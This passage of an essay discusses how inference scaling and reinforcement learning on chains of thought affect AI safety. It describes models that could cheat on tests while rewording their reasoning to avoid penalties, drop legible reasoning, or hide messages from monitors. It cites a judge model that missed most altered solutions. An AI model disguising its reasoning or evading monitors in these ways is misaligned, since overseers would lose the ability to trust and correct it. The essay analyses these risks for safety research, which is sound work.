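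Such estimates will be unreliable wherever a curve levels off or a new ability appears only after a model has worked for a long time. Brown notes that if a model can operate for months, the only way to be certain how it behaves after a month is to run it for a month. He also sees a benefit in spending heavily today, because researchers can find out what models will later do cheaply and prepare for it. He suggests that a capability costing $1 million now might cost $100 next year. At Epoch AI's rate, that 10,000-fold fall would take four to six years, so researchers may have more time to prepare than he implies.

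Laws that depend on training compute face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. In his February essay, he described this as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but by October he wrote only that it complicates the strategy, because inference gains often level off and the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

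He revised his view of stolen models in a similar way. In February he argued that theft becomes less attractive if most of the cost lies in running the model, and Kidd thought that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output. The October version makes an exception for someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon, who may need only a few answers and can afford to spend heavily on them. In that case, inference scaling increases the number of models worth stealing.

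### What RL rewards, and whether people can read the result

RL raises a different concern because it changes the weights according to what earns a reward. Kidd was at first mildly optimistic because he expected RL on chains of thought to amount to process-based supervision, in which the developer rewards good reasoning steps. He considered this safer than outcome-based supervision, which rewards only the result and may reinforce whatever produced it. He later added a note saying that he no longer believed this, and that more RL on chains of thought would be bad for safety.

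The note credits a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected much of the RL to be based on outcomes and thought that mixing the two kinds of feedback is less safe than rewarding outcomes alone. If a developer penalises any chain that mentions cheating on a test, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating and describing it in other words. RL favours the second option if cheating also raises the reward for the final result. If the reward doesn't depend on the chain's wording, the model has less reason to disguise anything, and the chain is more likely to show how it reached the answer.

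Another commenter distinguished faithfulness from legibility, which people often confuse. A chain is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and legible if a person can follow it. Rewarding outcomes should favour faithfulness, because the model benefits from using what it has written. But it does nothing to keep the text legible, and the model may develop shorthand that people don't understand. A third commenter expected pressure to save money by shortening chains to make them even harder to follow.

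The training runs described since then support some of the premises. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero almost entirely for outcomes. Meta and Microsoft AI both penalised long reasoning during RL, so the pressure to shorten chains is real, although a shorter chain may just have less padding. Wen and colleagues also showed that outcome rewards give the same credit to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as to sound reasoning.

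These results are weaker evidence about whether a model would hide what it is doing. The closest evidence is about how well overseers catch problems. Kidd hoped that people working with language models could catch hidden plans in a chain of thought, including messages concealed in innocent-looking text. But one judge model that Taşaltı and colleagues tested accepted 92% of the solutions in which they had altered a number. A monitor might be better at spotting suspicious intentions than altered numbers, but if a judge misses plain arithmetic errors, there is little reason to trust it to catch errors that a model has been rewarded for concealing.

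Kidd welcomed inference scaling mainly because long chains give overseers more to read than immediate answers do. But if RL makes those chains useful, the training that produces the text also shapes what it reveals. Kidd's optimism also depended on developers building models that continue to reason in words. During training, Meta's Coconut method replaces the written steps of a chain with internal vectors, one step at a time, leaving no readable text in their place. Kidd thought adopting such a method for a modest gain in performance could be a tremendous mistake. He also worried that outsiders might not notice the change, since OpenAI doesn't show users o1's chain of thought. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the decision to hide it was not contentious within the company, and compared it to keeping a frontier model's weights private.
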